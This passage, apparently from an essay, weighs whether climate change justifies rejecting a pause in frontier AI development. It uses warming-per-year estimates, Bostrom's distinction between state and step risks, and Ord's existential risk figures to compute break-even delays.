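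Technology and policy also affect each other. Governments found it much easier to support solar power once it became cheap, and supporting a battery at half today's price would take less political courage than supporting a carbon tax. Schmidt's complaint that people aren't organised to meet the climate goals is therefore partly an argument for inventions that need less organisation. It is a weaker argument for AI that manages grids and buildings, because companies and governments would have to organise to adopt it. For example, policies that open electricity data to others cover only 10% of the world's electricity use.

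### Whether AI would arrive in time

The world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, although CO₂ emissions may have peaked in 2025. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, an article on the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, that the International Energy Agency still sees a way to return to 1.5°C by 2100, but only after decades in which warming reaches 1.7°C.

Each trillion tonnes of CO₂ that people emit warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so one year of emissions, at 35 billion tonnes, adds about 0.016°C. If frontier AI would end all those emissions on the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, each year that a halt delayed it would add roughly that much warming.

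| Length of the halt | Extra warming if emissions stay level |
|---|---|
| Six months | 0.008°C |
| Ten years | 0.16°C |
| Fifty years | 0.8°C |

The actual harm from a pause would be smaller, because no invention can immediately replace the world's power stations, furnaces and cars, and other measures may reduce emissions in the meantime. The climate is therefore a very weak reason to reject a short pause. It is a stronger reason to reject a halt of many decades, if AI could end emissions and nothing else would.

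AI could also be useful after the world has missed its climate goals. Bringing the temperature back down will probably require removing CO₂ from the air, which is still very expensive. A cheap method would be valuable in 2040 or 2060 and could undo some of the warming that a delay had caused, though it couldn't reverse extinctions or deaths from heat.

### Whether the bet weakens action now

People who expect AI to solve climate change later may see less reason to cut emissions today. Joshi calls one version of this "tactical fatalism", in which prominent technology figures declare the climate goals essentially unreachable. He counts Schmidt among them. Such a prediction can be partly self-fulfilling if officials believe it and stop trying.

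Joshi also lists places where data centres have already weakened climate plans. American electricity companies cite new demand from data centres as a reason to keep coal plants open. Australia's Climate Change Authority recommended weaker targets for 2035 partly because of that demand. These examples show that data centres make targets harder to meet, but not that officials did less because they were waiting for AI to save the climate, which would be much harder to prove.

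Spending on AI can also help clean energy. The IEA thinks the boom could speed up innovation in electricity, and one data centre operator has signed an agreement for the largest battery project ever by energy capacity. So AI spending isn't certain to harm present climate action. But delaying emissions cuts in the hope that AI will solve climate change is still a poor bet. If AI has a 30% chance of solving it, there is a 70% chance that the world will need every cut it could have made while it waited.

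### State risks and step risks

The strategic argument relies on a distinction from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and it doesn't depend on AI cutting emissions soon. A state risk is a danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. People who live below an active volcano face a state risk, and they can halve it by moving away in half the time. A step risk is a danger incurred once, during a transition. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

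Nuclear war is mostly a state risk, because it could break out in any year that countries have the weapons. Building superintelligence is mostly a step risk. If it went well, the superintelligence might remove many state risks, for example by helping countries keep the peace. If waiting did nothing to make the transition safer, delay would only prolong humanity's exposure to the state risks.

Bostrom also argued that the order of inventions matters, because superintelligence could protect people from other dangerous technologies, but those technologies would do little to make superintelligence safer. Developing superintelligence first might therefore spare people the dangers they would face from other technologies if it came last. This counts against halting AI while equally dangerous research continues in other fields.

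However, people can reduce a step risk by preparing for it. For example, someone who has a week before crossing a minefield can use the time to find a map. The strategic argument therefore depends on how fast the other dangers accumulate and how fast safety research makes superintelligence less dangerous.

### What Ord's estimate implies for climate change

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that climate change would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. Such a catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's potential. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, the risk over ten years is about 1 in 10,000.

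Ord put the risk from AI that doesn't share human aims at about 1 in 10. If ten more years of safety research reduced that risk only from 10% to 9.9%, the 0.1-point reduction would still be ten times the 0.01 points of climate risk added by the delay. Even a reduction to 9.98% would outweigh the added climate risk.

These figures are one careful person's judgements, and spreading the risk evenly is a simplification, since warming builds up and later decades are probably more dangerous. But the conclusion holds even if the figures are far off. If climate change were ten times as likely to end civilisation as Ord thought, a ten-year delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. The calculation also favours the strategic argument by assuming that a successful superintelligence would remove the whole climate risk at once.

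### The harm that falls short of extinction

Ord's estimate covers only existential risk, so it leaves out nearly all the harm that climate change does. Extreme heat killed an estimated 50,000 people in Europe in the summer of 2026, according to IEA figures in 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026). The Energy Transitions Commission puts the economic damage from climate change at about 1% of the world's output each year.

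Counting deaths makes the two kinds of harm comparable. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.01-percentage-point risk of extinction amounts to 800,000 deaths on average. Suppose, purely for illustration, that climate change kills 500,000 people a year and that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from its first day. A ten-year delay would lead to 5 million ordinary deaths, about six times as many as the existential risk adds, so leaving them out is a serious omission.

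Yet they barely change the comparison with AI. Cutting the risk of extinction from AI by 0.07 percentage points would save 5.6 million people on average, nearly enough to offset both kinds of climate death, and a cut of 0.08 points would more than offset them. Someone who thinks that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone, or that more time wouldn't make it safer, will still conclude that the delay would cause more deaths than it prevents.

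Superintelligence also couldn't immediately prevent all deaths from climate change, since the CO₂ already in the air would keep the planet warm for a long time. Ordinary technology could prevent many of them sooner. In emerging economies outside China, about 85% of households face high temperatures, but fewer than 20% have air conditioning. Google's Flood Hub, which uses specialised AI, already warns of floods up to five days ahead in more than 80 countries. Air conditioning and Flood Hub would both remain available if frontier AI development were halted.

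### How other dangers change the sum

Climate change is a small part of the existential risk that superintelligence might remove. Ord thought engineered pandemics were more than 30 times as dangerous as climate change. The table spreads his estimates evenly over the century.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for 100 years | Risk in ten years, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
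| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Natural disasters and natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 each | 0.002 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.33 |
| Other dangers that people create | 1 in 50 | 0.20 |
| Dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 | 0.33 |
| Total | | About 0.9 |

To break even, a ten-year delay now has to reduce the risk from AI by about 0.9 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.1%. If safety research cut the risk by 10% a year, it would fall to 3.5% over the decade and the delay would be well worth it. If research cut it by only 1% a year, the risk would fall to 9.0%, and the gain and the loss would almost cancel out. The strategic argument is therefore much stronger when it rests on pandemics than on the climate.

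Replacing the yearly death rate in Bostrom's model of delay with λ, the yearly risk of extinction from dangers other than AI, gives the launch time that maximizes humanity's chance of survival. If the risk from AI falls at a rate *k*, that time comes when the risk reaches λ/(λ + *k*). With *k* at 10% a year and climate change as the only other danger, the threshold is 0.01%, and a risk that starts at 10% takes about 69 years to reach it. With all of Ord's dangers included, the threshold is 0.9% and the wait is about 24 years. This calculation includes only humanity's survival and gives no weight to the people who would die of other causes during the wait.

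It also assumes that the other dangers stay the same whether or not AI development continues, which is doubtful for the largest of them. AI can help people design biological weapons, so a halt might make an engineered pandemic less likely, and the wait would then be safer than Ord's figures suggest. Governments can also reduce the danger without superintelligence, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and preparing vaccines in advance. But biologists' tools will keep getting cheaper during a halt, and people will still be able to misuse existing AI models. If those trends raised the yearly risk faster than governments could lower it, a long halt would be harder to justify, even to someone who thought climate change gave no reason to hurry.
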